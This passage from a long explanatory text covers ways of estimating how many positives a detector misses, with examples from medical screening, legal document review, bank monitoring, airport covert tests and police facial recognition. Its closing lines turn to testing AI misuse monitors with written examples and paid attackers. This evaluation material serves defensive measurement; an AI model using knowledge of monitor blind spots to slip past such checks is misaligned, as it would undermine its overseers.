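The EU's interim rules on child sexual abuse material, adopted in 2021, were more specific. They allowed email and messaging providers to scan for such material despite the usual confidentiality rules, and required those that did so to report the number and ratio of false positives for each technology. They didn't require providers to report misses. The emphasis on false positives is understandable, because a false alarm can expose an innocent person's private messages and lead to a report to the police. Measuring misses would also intrude further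 on privacy, because people would have to read a sample of the private messages that the software had passed. But without a count of misses, legislators can't tell from these reports what share of the abuse the scanning catches.

### Test sets built from past flags

Organisations also build tests from their field records. This takes little extra work because investigators have already checked the flagged cases, but the test set contains the positives that an earlier version of the detector caught and few of those it missed.

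Suppose there are 1,000 positives, 700 of a familiar kind and 300 of a kind that the detector never recognises. Its past flags include only the familiar kind. If a new version catches 95% of the familiar positives and none of the others, a test on past flags will give a miss rate of 5%. The true miss rate is 33.5%, because the new version misses 35 familiar positives and all 300 unfamiliar ones. For this reason, the true miss rate is normally at least as high as the measured one, and it could be far higher.

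*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful test that still had this weakness. The researchers' program searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel below the ocean's surface. Experts check its results, but they mainly review the images it scores as most likely to contain a wave. For the test, the researchers set aside 30,740 images that experts had already checked, fixed the detection threshold in advance, and scored the sealed images once.

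| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | 93% | 83% |
| Five weeks of real use | 79% | 67% |

Sealing the test set kept the researchers from tuning the program to it, but the set still lacked any waves that the experts had never looked for. In a separate development set, every version of the program missed the same 34 of 865 known waves. Pinelo and colleagues call this number a minimum, because experts are less likely to have seen the kinds of waves that the program consistently rejects.

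Inherited blind spots probably don't explain the whole drop in performance. When the researchers tested the program on images that experts had checked after the test set was fixed, precision had already fallen to an estimated 81%, so conditions may have changed as well. The 67% recall may be too high, because the experts' review in real use also followed the program's scores.

Almost all of the 2,587 waves that the program missed in those five weeks had scores above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pinelo and colleagues interpret these scores as signs of ambiguity, not confident rejection. That may be right, but experts who seldom review the lowest-scoring images would rarely find waves that the program had confidently rejected. The researchers say they can't correct for this afterwards because the review queue gave some images no chance of selection. In future, they would need to select some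 images for review at random.

### A checklist for reading a field record

- Identify the denominator. A percentage of flags, removals or complaints is not a percentage of positives.
- Ask how a miss would get into the record. If it takes a complaint, estimate how many victims or witnesses would know that there was something to complain about.
- Find out who decided that a flag was correct, and whether they relied on evidence or only on a second look at the same data.
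- Recalculate precision with the unresolved flags counted as right, then as wrong, and report both results.
- Check whether a flag made confirmation more likely, as a failed polygraph makes a confession more likely.
- When a score improves, look at the number of flags and the share confirmed over the same period. More false alarms can raise a badly designed score.
- If the record includes a test, ask where its positives came from. If they came from earlier flags, treat the miss rate as a minimum.

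## Estimating misses by auditing the cases a detector passed

The direct remedy for a skewed review queue, like the one for the satellite images, is to find the true status of a random sample of the passed cases and scale up the number of misses to all passed cases.

In the 10,000-case example, the detector flagged 500 cases, of which 300 were positive, and passed the other 9,500. Suppose an auditor checks a random 950 of the passed cases, or one in ten, and finds 10 positives. The detector then missed about 100 positives among the 9,500, so its recall is about 75% (300 of 400). This estimate is uncertain because the sample could easily have contained a few more or fewer positives. The exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48 to 183 misses, which corresponds to a recall between 62% and 86%.

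That range is wide, but it rules out the alternative in which the detector missed 2,700 positives and had a recall of 10%. A much smaller audit of 50 random cases would also have ruled this out, because it would have included about 14 positives if the detector had missed that many.

### How many passed cases to check

If an auditor checks only 100 passed cases and finds no positives, the zero-miss bound from the certification tests applies. Up to 3% of passed cases could still be positive, which is about 280 misses, so the audit shows only that recall is above about 52%. To show that recall is at least R, the auditor needs a clean sample of roughly this size:

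sample size = 3 × passed cases × R ÷ (true flags × (1 − R))

| Recall to show | 9,500 passed cases | 1,000,000 passed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | 10,000 |
| 75% | 285 | 30,000 |
| 90% | 855 | 90,000 |

Both columns assume 300 true flags. The second column is much larger because the same number of misses is harder to find among a million cases.

An audit of a good detector can also turn up missed positives. If the detector's recall is 97%, it has missed about nine positives, and a random sample of 855 of the 9,500 passed cases has about a 57% chance of including at least one of them. An auditor who finds one or two should recalculate the range rather than draw new samples until one contains no positives.

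### Correcting for uneven checking

Often nobody has planned an audit, but someone has checked a few passed cases anyway, as when a doctor orders a biopsy for a man with a normal PSA result. Begg and Greenes published a correction for such data in 1983, which Alonzo derives from Bayes' rule (the upright bar means "given that"):

recall = P(positive | flagged) × P(flagged) ÷ [P(positive | flagged) × P(flagged) + P(positive | passed) × P(passed)]

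The top line is the share of all cases that are true flags. The bottom line adds the share that are misses, which gives the prevalence. The log supplies P(flagged) and P(passed), and the checked cases in each group supply the other two probabilities. In terms of counts:

recall = F × f ÷ (F × f + P × p)

F and P are the numbers of flagged and passed cases, and f and p are the shares of checked cases in each group that were positive. In the 10,000-case example, F × f is 500 × 60%, or 300, and P × p is 9,500 × 10/950, or 100, so the formula gives 300/400, or 75%, as before.

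The correction assumes that among both flagged and passed cases, the checked ones are typical of the unchecked ones. People may check flagged cases more often, but their choice must not depend on anything unrecorded that is related to the true status. A random audit satisfies this assumption by design. If the choice depends on something recorded, such as a patient's age, an analyst can apply the formula separately to each age group. Alternatively, the analyst can weight each checked case by one divided by its chance of being checked, so a case with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten.

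Alonzo applies the correction to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain. The detector was stress echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart under strain, and the reference standard was an X-ray of the arteries.

| | Patients | Checked | Found to have heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the scan | 80 | 50 | 43 |
| Passed by the scan | 407 | 28 | 15 |

Among the checked patients alone, recall was 74% (43 of 58). Correcting for the unchecked patients lowered it to 24%, because 15 of the 28 checked patients that the detector had passed were positive, which implies about 218 positives among all 407 it passed.

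The 24% recall estimate may well be too low. Doctors examined only 28 of the patients who passed, and they probably didn't choose them at random. If patients with heart disease were five times as likely as those without it to be among the 28, the scan missed about 76 cases and its recall was 47%. Alonzo describes a version of the correction that takes this ratio into account, but notes that researchers seldom know it. Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, recall could be anywhere from 10% to 83%. The uncorrected figures from the checked patients, 74% recall and a 35% false alarm rate, are still the wrong ones to use, because no set of results for the unchecked patients could produce both.

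### When the audit finds only a few misses

The corrected figure depends heavily on the number of misses found, which is often tiny. Cronin and Vickers imagine a cancer scan that flags 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the flagged patients and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients the scan did not flag, so each cancer they find in that group counts as ten in the estimate.

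| Cancers found among the 40 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected recall | 100% | 87% | 77% | 69% | 63% | 57% |

A different result for one patient can change recall by 13 percentage points. The first column is especially misleading because the formula always gives 100% when the audit finds no misses, even if it checked only a few cases.

Cronin and Vickers also simulated 5,000 patients whose true status they knew. The detector's true AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, was 0.750 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They then drew five samples of the same patients, each time checking about 10% of them and favouring those with high scores. The samples contained between 0 and 4 misses, meaning positives with below-median scores, and the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. The lowest value came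 from a sample with two misses and the highest from the one with four, so the estimate depends on which misses turn up and how much weight each one carries, as well as how many there are.

Over 2,000 simulations, the corrected AUC was about right on average, but a single study of 5,000 patients was no more precise than a fully checked study of 100. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Checking more patients did not help if almost none of those with low scores were checked. When Cronin and Vickers checked 60% of patients in this way, the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

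The same problem occurs in published research. A study of a cervical cancer test fully examined 122 of its 435 participants, found no misses, and reported a corrected recall of 100%. A single miss would have reduced that figure to 70%. By contrast, a heart study with 32 misses reported a recall of 65%, which would have been 68% with 25 misses and 62% with 40. The number of misses found is therefore a better guide to an audit's reliability than the number of cases checked. With ten misses, as in the 10,000-case example, one more or one fewer changes recall by about two points.

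### Biopsies of men who passed the PSA test

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial is a rare medical study that checked passed cases on a large scale. Men in its placebo group had a PSA test and a rectal examination every year for seven years. During that time, doctors recommended a biopsy if PSA rose above 4.0 ng/ml or the examination was abnormal. At the end, they recommended one to every man without a cancer diagnosis, whatever his PSA.

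Nearly 3,000 of the men who had a biopsy at the end of the trial had never had a PSA above 4.0 or an abnormal examination. About 15% of them had cancer. *Does It Make Sense to Perform Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Men*, a later study, quotes the trial's rates by PSA level, which rose from 6.6% in the lowest band to 26.9% between 3.1 and 4.0. Misses were therefore most common just below the threshold, but they occurred at every level.

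In *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, Ankerst, Chi and colleagues used the wider placebo group to estimate that a PSA cut-off of 4.1 ng/ml had a recall of 20.5% and a false alarm rate of 6.2%. Lowering the cut-off to 1.1 ng/ml raised recall to 83%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 61%.

Studies of ordinary practice had suggested a much higher recall. Hoffman, Gilliland and colleagues (2002), in *Prostate-specific antigen testing accuracy in community practice*, matched the PSA results of 41,261 men in the Albuquerque area with biopsy records. Only 6.3% of the men had a biopsy within a year of the test, and among those men a cut-off of 4 had a recall of 86%. But Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged that men with a PSA of 4 or more were 15 times as likely to have a biopsy as men with a lower PSA. Using that factor in the formula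 for the polygraph studies reduces the apparent recall of 86% to about 29%, close to the trial's estimate.

The two figures shouldn't match exactly. The trial admitted only men with a PSA of 3.0 or less, which probably lowered its recall by leaving out cancers that were easy to detect. In Albuquerque, many of the men who had a biopsy despite a normal PSA presumably had some other sign of cancer, which would make 29% too low.

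The trial did not check everyone either, since about 35% of the men in Ankerst and colleagues' analysis never had a biopsy. A reader responding to BMJ's *Study highlights insensitivity of PSA screening* (2005) pointed out that men with a PSA above 4.0 or an abnormal examination were more likely to have had a biopsy. That would make recall look higher than it was, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the test missed most cancers.

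A stronger objection is that many of these cancers didn't need to be found. Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports a warning that cancers at low PSA levels are less likely to matter clinically and may not benefit from early detection. Only about 15% of the cancers in men with normal results were of a more aggressive grade, so about 2% of those men had one. The PSA test was also better at distinguishing aggressive cancers from everything else, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.68 for all cancers. The 20.5% is therefore a fair estimate of recall for any cancer a biopsy can find, but probably too low for the cancers that screening is meant to catch. An auditor has to decide what counts as a positive before looking at any passed cases, because a broader definition can add far more misses than correct detections.

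### Sampling discarded documents in lawsuits

Parties to American lawsuits must hand over relevant documents, and they often use search terms or software to find these among hundreds of thousands of files. To check what the search missed, lawyers run an "elusion test", in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

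*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law journal article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, warns lawyers not to assume that 3% elusion means 97% recall. In its example, software flags 100,000 of a million documents, and 55,000 of those are relevant. If 5% of the 900,000 discarded documents are also relevant (5% elusion), the software has missed 45,000 and its recall is only 55%. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software, but the calculation does not favour its product.

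In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), a patent dispute, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the court's special master scaled this up to about 530 relevant documents among roughly 660,000. The exact binomial confidence interval runs from about 70 to 2,000. The elusion rate, which is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, also doesn't show whether 530 is a lot, since that depends on how many relevant documents Deal Genius had already found.

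O2COOL then asked for a targeted search of the discarded documents. It found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. This was no reason to doubt the elusion test, though the special master thought it was. A random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 90% of the time, and the estimate of 530 already implied that many more remained to be found. But he was right that an elusion rate of 0.08% could mislead. He ordered Deal Genius to produce 18 more documents from a second search, which seems sensible given what the sample had suggested.

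Elusion tests typically use 1,000 to 2,400 documents. Lawyers often cite 385 documents as the sample needed to measure recall to within five percentage points. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that all 385 must be relevant. If 2% of the collection is relevant, a random sample would need about 19,000 documents to include that many.

They give another example with 500,000 documents, of which an earlier sample suggested that 10,000 were relevant. The software flags 8,500, and a sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains 10 relevant ones. They estimate recall at 67%, with a range of 41% to 83%. The range is this wide partly because they treat the 10,000 as fixed. If reviewers had read the flagged documents and confirmed about 6,700 as relevant, the same sample of discarded documents would put recall between 53% and 80%. So when people are going to read the flagged documents anyway, it is worth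 counting the relevant ones.

The people who read the sample make mistakes too. Ahmadia and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of relevant documents. Wrongly marking even a few negatives as positive can matter just as much when positives are rare. In the 10,000-case example, if the auditor does this to 1% of negatives, the sample of 950 will appear to contain about 19 positives instead of 10, and estimated recall will fall from 75% to about 61%. A second reading of the apparent misses would catch many of these errors with little extra work.

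Reviewers who know that the software discarded a document may also tend to agree with it. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) notes that recall estimates are valid only if the relevance judgments are independent, and that lawyers seldom meet this condition. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers first read each document without seeing the software's answer, then read it again with the answer and log any changes they make.

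The sample must also cover every stage at which relevant documents can be lost. If software selects documents for lawyers to read and the lawyers then reject some, relevant documents can be lost at either stage. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the unread documents can make recall look too high, and advises also sampling the documents people have read.

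Courts have mostly left the details to the parties. In litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, a federal court required disclosure of recall and prevalence but did not set a minimum for either. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* reported that, as of January 2021, no recognised body had set standards for these tools or certified a method for validating them. Ahmadia and colleagues reject the common belief that a review is complete once recall reaches 75% or 80%, because the rules require a reasonable search, proportionate to the case. That seems fair, but a party could use that flexibility to excuse almost any result unless it has agreed to a target beforehand.

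### Bank transactions below the alert threshold

Banks use software to look for signs of money laundering, and investigators review the transactions that exceed an alert threshold. In below-threshold testing, they also review some that fall below it. If many of these look suspicious, the bank has reason to lower the threshold.

New York's Part 504 rule, which took effect in 2017, requires the banks it covers to test their monitoring programmes before and after introducing them and to keep reviewing whether the thresholds are suitable. It does not require them to randomly sample everything the software passed. Federal guidance issued in 2011 encouraged banks to compare their models' output with actual outcomes. Federal prosecutors, who charged U.S. Bank in 2018 over its money-laundering controls, said the bank had limited alerts to suit its staffing and had stopped below-threshold testing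 after the tests showed that it was missing suspicious transactions.

A bank that samples only transactions just under the threshold can learn whether to move the threshold, but not how many suspicious transactions it misses in total. Banks also seldom find out whether a customer was laundering money, so a "positive" in these tests is usually a transaction that an investigator thinks the bank should report. The result therefore depends on the investigators' judgment as well as on the software.

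### Sampling by score

Concentrating on cases near the threshold can still save a lot of work if the auditor samples the rest too. Most detectors give each case a score, and misses are often more common among the higher-scoring passed cases, as they were in the prostate trial. The auditor can divide the passed cases into bands by score, check a larger share of the higher bands, and scale up each band separately:

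estimated misses = sum over bands of (cases in the band × positives found ÷ cases checked)

Suppose that in the 10,000-case example, 500 of the passed cases scored just under the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 misses. The other 9,000 scored lower and contain 20. If the auditor checks 120 of the 500 and 260 of the 9,000, the estimate of total misses has a standard error of about 30. A simple random sample of 950 passed cases would have roughly the same standard error, so sampling the two groups separately reduces the number of cases to check by 60%.

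Sampling the lower band so lightly makes the estimate unstable. A sample of 260 from that band will contain none of its 20 positives about 56% of the time, and if it does contain one, that single case adds about 35 to the estimate. Simulations by Cronin and Vickers sampled low scores even more lightly. They checked 34% of patients in the top tenth of scores but only 0.6% of those in the bottom tenth, where each positive found would count as about 167.

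Finding no positives in a sample from the lower band therefore doesn't mean that the band has none. After a check of 260 cases, the band could still contain up to about 103 positives, and recall could be as low as 62% even if the estimate for the upper band were exactly right. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 20 positives, the auditor would have to check about 1,250 of the 9,000 cases, more than in the whole simple audit.

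Skipping the lower band is much worse. An auditor who checked only the upper band would estimate 80 misses and report a recall of 79%, whether the lower band contained 20 positives or 2,000. With 2,000 positives there, the true recall would be 13%. As with the satellite images, no weighting can correct this afterwards.

In a master's thesis, *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms with Imperfect ML*, Leipus (2026) simulated a similar tradeoff in content moderation. Sampling guided by a classifier could make prevalence estimates much less variable, but it could also bias them if the classifier's error rates or thresholds were poorly matched to the true prevalence. The simulations don't show how often this bias occurs on real platforms.

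Low-scoring positives are a particular risk when the detector is retrained on its reviewers' answers. Document review software often works this way, and shows reviewers the highest-scoring documents first. If it initially scores one kind of relevant document near zero, reviewers may never see an example that would correct it. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend periodically sampling the low-ranked documents to check for this. The sample should be random within that group, and the auditor should fix its size before seeing any results, because a few batches without positives will make it tempting to stop early. If positives are too rare for any sample of practical size to find, the auditor will need a second detector that works differently, or planted cases.

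## Estimating misses from independent sources and planted cases

When positives are rare, an auditor can read thousands of cases the detector passed without finding one. It often takes less work to start with known positives and count how many the detector flagged. A second source may have found them, they may have come to light later, or testers may have planted them. The arithmetic is easy, but the estimated miss rate is only right if the known positives are about as hard for the detector to catch as the unknown ones.

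### Comparing the detector with a second source

To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. This method is called capture–recapture. For a detector, the true flags are the marked fish and the positives found by an outside source are the second catch. The Lincoln–Petersen estimator, named after two biologists, gives:

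estimated positives = A × B ÷ M

estimated recall = M ÷ B

A is the number of true flags, B is the number of positives the outside source found, and M is the number that appear in both lists.

In the 10,000-case example, the detector correctly flagged 300 cases. Suppose another agency, investigating the same cases for its own reasons, finds 60 positives, and the detector had already flagged 45 of them. Recall is about 75% (45 of 60), and the total number of positives is about 400 (300 × 60 ÷ 45), as in the random audit. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 62% to 85%, almost the same as the range from checking 950 passed cases. Sixty known positives are as informative as 950 passed cases because nearly all of the 950 are negatives.

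The estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it can't be calculated at all when there is no overlap. Chapman's version reduces this problem:

estimated positives = (A + 1) × (B + 1) ÷ (M + 1) − 1

With an overlap of 45, the Chapman estimator gives 398, so the correction hardly matters. If the outside source had found only 4 positives, 1 of which the detector had flagged, Lincoln–Petersen would give 1,200 and Chapman about 750, and neither estimate would be very reliable.

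Both formulas assume that the two lists cover the same cases and that someone has matched them correctly. If misspelled names hide 5 of the 45 matches, recall appears to be 67% instead of 75%. If 10 of the outside source's 60 positives are mistakes that the detector correctly left unflagged, true recall on that list is 90%.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the outside source finds the detector's misses as readily as its true flags. Often both find the obvious cases. Suppose there are really 600 positives, half of them obvious and half subtle:

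| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Flagged by the detector | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Found by the outside source | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Found by both | 44 | 1 | 45 |

The totals in the last three rows are the same as before, so the formula again gives 400 positives and a recall of 75%, although the true recall is 50%. If the outside source had found 5 obvious positives and 55 subtle ones, the overlap would be 15 and the formula would underestimate recall at 25%.

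If the investigators know which cases are obvious and which are subtle, they can apply the formula to each group. Here that gives the right answer, 300, for both groups. But the estimate for the subtle cases depends on a single match, and a second match would have halved it to 150.

The recall estimate is also too high if a flag helps the outside source find the case, as when police find shell casings because a gunshot alert sent them to look. Complaints can make the estimate too low. People rarely complain about a harmful message that a filter blocked before they saw it, so a list of complaints consists mostly of misses. Adding a third source can show that two of the lists overlap more than independent lists would, but it can't reveal real cases that all three miss.

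### Waiting for missed cases to surface

Some missed positives are discovered later without anyone looking for them. In breast screening, doctors count "interval cancers", which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, these make up about 30% of cancers in screened women. Some grew quickly after the screening, some were present but invisible on the X-ray, and some were visible but missed by the radiologist.

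The Swedish MASAI trial used interval cancers to test whether AI could safely take over some of the radiologists' work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups and later excluded 19. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan to determine whether one or two radiologists should read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers then counted the interval cancers, which were those that appeared before the next screening or within two years of the last scheduled screening.

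| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The figures for cancers found at screening come from Sánchez's (2026) review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, which also reports a 44% fall in the number of scan readings.

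As designed, the trial ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the researchers said the trial was too small to show superiority on this measure. The evidence is better for the increase in recall, which came mostly from finding more cancers at screening.

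The table also suggests that follow-up did not reveal every miss. Because women were assigned at random, the two groups should have had nearly the same rate of cancer. But by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the standard group. Part of this gap may be chance. The rest presumably reflects cancers that AI-supported reading found early, while similar cancers in the standard group had not yet surfaced. If the whole gap counts as misses, recall in the standard group falls from 73.8% to about 63%. But some of these cancers might never have caused symptoms, and Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

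The 73.8% figure may also be too low. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-read the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in only 37 of the scans (31%). If the same share applied in Sweden and only those cancers counted as misses, recall in the standard group would be about 90%. That figure would be fair for judging radiologists, who can't report cancers that aren't visible on a scan, but a woman deciding how far to trust a clear result needs to know about those cancers too.

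Even visible misses are partly a matter of opinion. When Lång, Hofvind and colleagues reviewed 429 interval cancers in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), they needed a category of "minimal signs" between a true negative and a false negative. Reviewers who know that a woman developed cancer may also notice marks they would have ignored in a routine reading.

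Interval cancers are especially useful for testing AI because the human readers did not find them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial system by the share of known cancers that each placed in its highest risk category:

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
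| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

A buyer who tested the system only on cancers that radiologists had found at screening would think that the new version was better than the old one and caught nearly all cancers. But on interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the new version did no better than the old one and caught fewer than half. The first test is misleading because the system and the radiologists tend to find the same obvious cases. If interval cancers are 30% of the total, the new version's recall for all cancers is about 79%. No system could have caught every interval cancer, since some were not there at the time of the scan.

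The main drawback of this method is that it is slow. The MASAI researchers enrolled their last woman in December 2022 and published the interval-cancer results in January 2026. Their trial used the older of the two versions in the table. Follow-up also works only for cases that eventually come to light. A tumour usually does, but a spy or a money launderer may never be discovered and would then count as a correct pass.

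### Planting cases in the real stream

Testers who plant a positive in the real stream can find out immediately whether the detector catches it. Unlike in a certification test, the staff don't know they are being tested, and the equipment and working conditions are normal. The share of planted cases that the detector flags estimates its recall. Dividing the number of true flags in the field record by that share gives an estimate of the total number of real positives.

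#### Covert tests at airports

ABC News' *Undercover DHS tests find widespread security failures* reported in 2015 that undercover agents from the US Department of Homeland Security had posed as passengers and tried to carry mock explosives and weapons through airport checkpoints. Officials briefed on the results said that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests. That is a recall of 4%, and allowing for chance, the true recall was probably no higher than 12%. One agent set off the metal detector, which would have counted as a success in a test of the detector alone, but the screeners who then patted him down did not find the fake explosive taped to his back.

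Outsiders can't check the number of misses or tell whether screening has improved. Roth (2015), the department's Inspector General, told Congress that the official results of his covert tests were classified as secret. According to Techdirt's *TSA*, he did say that the latest results were "disappointing and troubling" and similar at every airport tested, and that the testers had no special knowledge or training. Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, counted eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. Members of Congress called another round in 2017 "disturbing", but Smith (2017), in *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*, reports that those results were also secret.

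Screeners probably catch far more than 4% of all weapons, because a passenger who has forgotten about a pistol in his bag is easier to catch than an agent who has hidden something under his clothes. But the checkpoints exist largely to stop people who hide things, and the covert tests are more relevant evidence of how often screeners catch those people.

#### Fake threats on the X-ray screen

Covert tests happen too rarely to measure how well each screener performs. Airports also use threat-image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual, and the software then reveals that the threat was fake and records whether the screener caught it.

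Planting fake threats can produce a lot of data. Suppose the software adds a fake threat to one bag in 50 and a screener looks at 6,000 bags a month. She will see 120 fake threats a month. If she misses 12 of them, her miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 17%.

Those pictures may be easier to spot than real threats. Screeners can learn to recognise pictures that the software reuses, and a picture added to a bag may not look quite like an object X-rayed inside it. The frequent fakes also make threats seem common, and in laboratory experiments people miss more targets when targets are rare. The fakes therefore probably help screeners catch real threats too, since screeners can't tell in advance which threats are fake, but their scores would overstate detection at a checkpoint that doesn't use projection. The scores also don't measure whether a colleague would find the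 object when searching the bag, or notice something hidden on a passenger's body.

#### Volunteers walking past police cameras

Police in Britain use live facial recognition to compare faces in the street with a watchlist of wanted or missing people. If someone on the list walks past unrecognised, the police normally never find out.

Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) describes how the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested for such misses. In the summer of 2022 it sent 405 people, mostly extras from acting agencies, to walk past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk, so the researchers knew when the software should have recognised someone. To avoid disrupting the police, they left the volunteers off the live watchlist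 and later ran the saved video against a list containing the volunteers and about 178,000 police custody photographs.

The software recognised the volunteers on 89% of about 4,000 walks at its default threshold. Other thresholds gave between 79% and 94%, with more false alarms at the settings that caught more people. Crowds made recognition harder, especially for shorter people. On the busiest day, the software recognised volunteers under 170 cm 77% of the time and taller ones 91%. The researchers ignored its matches for ordinary passers-by because they could not tell whether those were correct.

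The volunteers were easier to recognise than wanted people in several ways. They posed for their watchlist photographs around the time of the walks. Police photographs may be years old, as Jennings (2026) warns in *Equality impact assessment*, a document on facial recognition in Essex. The researchers told the volunteers to stay within the cameras' view and not to look down at their phones. The researchers also raised recall from 85% to 89% by relaxing the face-detection settings for the London footage, then reported the result on the same footage. However, Mansfield notes that compressing the video may have made recognition slightly worse than it would be live.

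A second trial suggests that location can matter even more. National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports on a replay of the 2022 footage through the software that Essex Police use. At the threshold of 55 used in Essex, the software also recognised 89%. But University of Cambridge researchers had tested the Essex system on site by having 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. At the same threshold, it recognised only 50.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

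That gap is too large to be chance. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says both studies found that conditions on site affect recognition, which may explain much of the gap. The force also says both showed that the software "performs at a high level". Old footage from London and Cardiff can't show how well cameras work in Chelmsford, so the Cambridge figure seems the better guide to what Essex Police are missing.

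The problem would not have shown up in the force's own record. Jennings reports that over 76 deployments the cameras saw about 2.6 million faces and gave 350 positive alerts and 4 false ones. The cameras missed about 43 people on the watchlist if recall was 89%, or about 340 if it was 50.7%, but precision is about 99% in both cases.

Using actors also let the Cambridge researchers compare recall between groups of people. They found that the system was more likely to recognise men than women, and Black participants than others. Essex Police paused their deployments while they investigated, and resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* then reported a company announcement of 57 arrests and no false matches among 353,000 faces, but these figures don't cover misses either.

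#### Choosing which cases to plant

As in a certification test, the recall measured with planted cases depends on the mix of easy and hard ones. In the 600-positive example, testers would measure a recall of about 80% if they planted only obvious cases and about 20% if they planted only subtle ones. Usually nobody knows the mix among real cases.

It is therefore better to plant several kinds of case and report recall for each. Some should copy misses found through audits or complaints, not just cases flagged in the past. The same applies to testing the monitors on AI services with planted requests. Testers also need to remove the planted cases from the field record afterwards. If they leave 60 planted positives in the original example and the detector flagged 45 of them, its apparent precision rises from 60% to 63% although the detector hasn't changed.

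### Choosing a method

| Method | Main cost | Main assumption | Likely error in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of passed cases | Reading hundreds or thousands of cases | Reviewers can tell positives from negatives | Little bias if reviewers are accurate, but a wide range if positives are rare |
| Overlap with a second source | Matching two sets of records | The source finds misses as readily as true flags | Usually too high; too low if the source mostly receives misses |
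| Later outcomes | Years of follow-up | Missed positives surface, and new ones don't appear | Too high if many never surface; too low if many are new |
| Planted cases | Testers, secrecy and some disruption | Planted cases are as hard to catch as real ones | Too high if they are easy; too low if testers design them to get through |

A second source is often the easiest place to start, because the records may already exist. If it suggests that recall is poor, and it does not consist mainly of complaints about misses, the owner probably has enough evidence to start fixing the detector. A good result needs more checking, because recall will also look good if the detector and the second source miss the same cases.

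A random audit can provide that check. In the 600-positive example, overlap with the outside source gave an estimated recall of 75%. The detector had missed 300 positives among the 9,500 cases it passed, so a random sample of 950 of those cases would contain about 30 positives. The resulting recall estimate would be about 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 60%, which excludes 75%. If positives are too rare for an audit to find, the owner will have to rely on planted cases, with no direct way to check whether they resemble the real ones.

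## Testing AI misuse monitors before release

Like anyone who plants test cases, AI developers don't know what mix of easy and hard cases real misuse would bring. Some kinds of dangerous request have never turned up in real use, so developers write examples themselves. They also pay people to attack the system. Since 2025 OpenAI has published recall figures of 75% to 96% for its monitors. Each figure applies to a set of cases that OpenAI assembled, and none estimates the share of real misuse that the monitors catch.

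### How a layered monitor works

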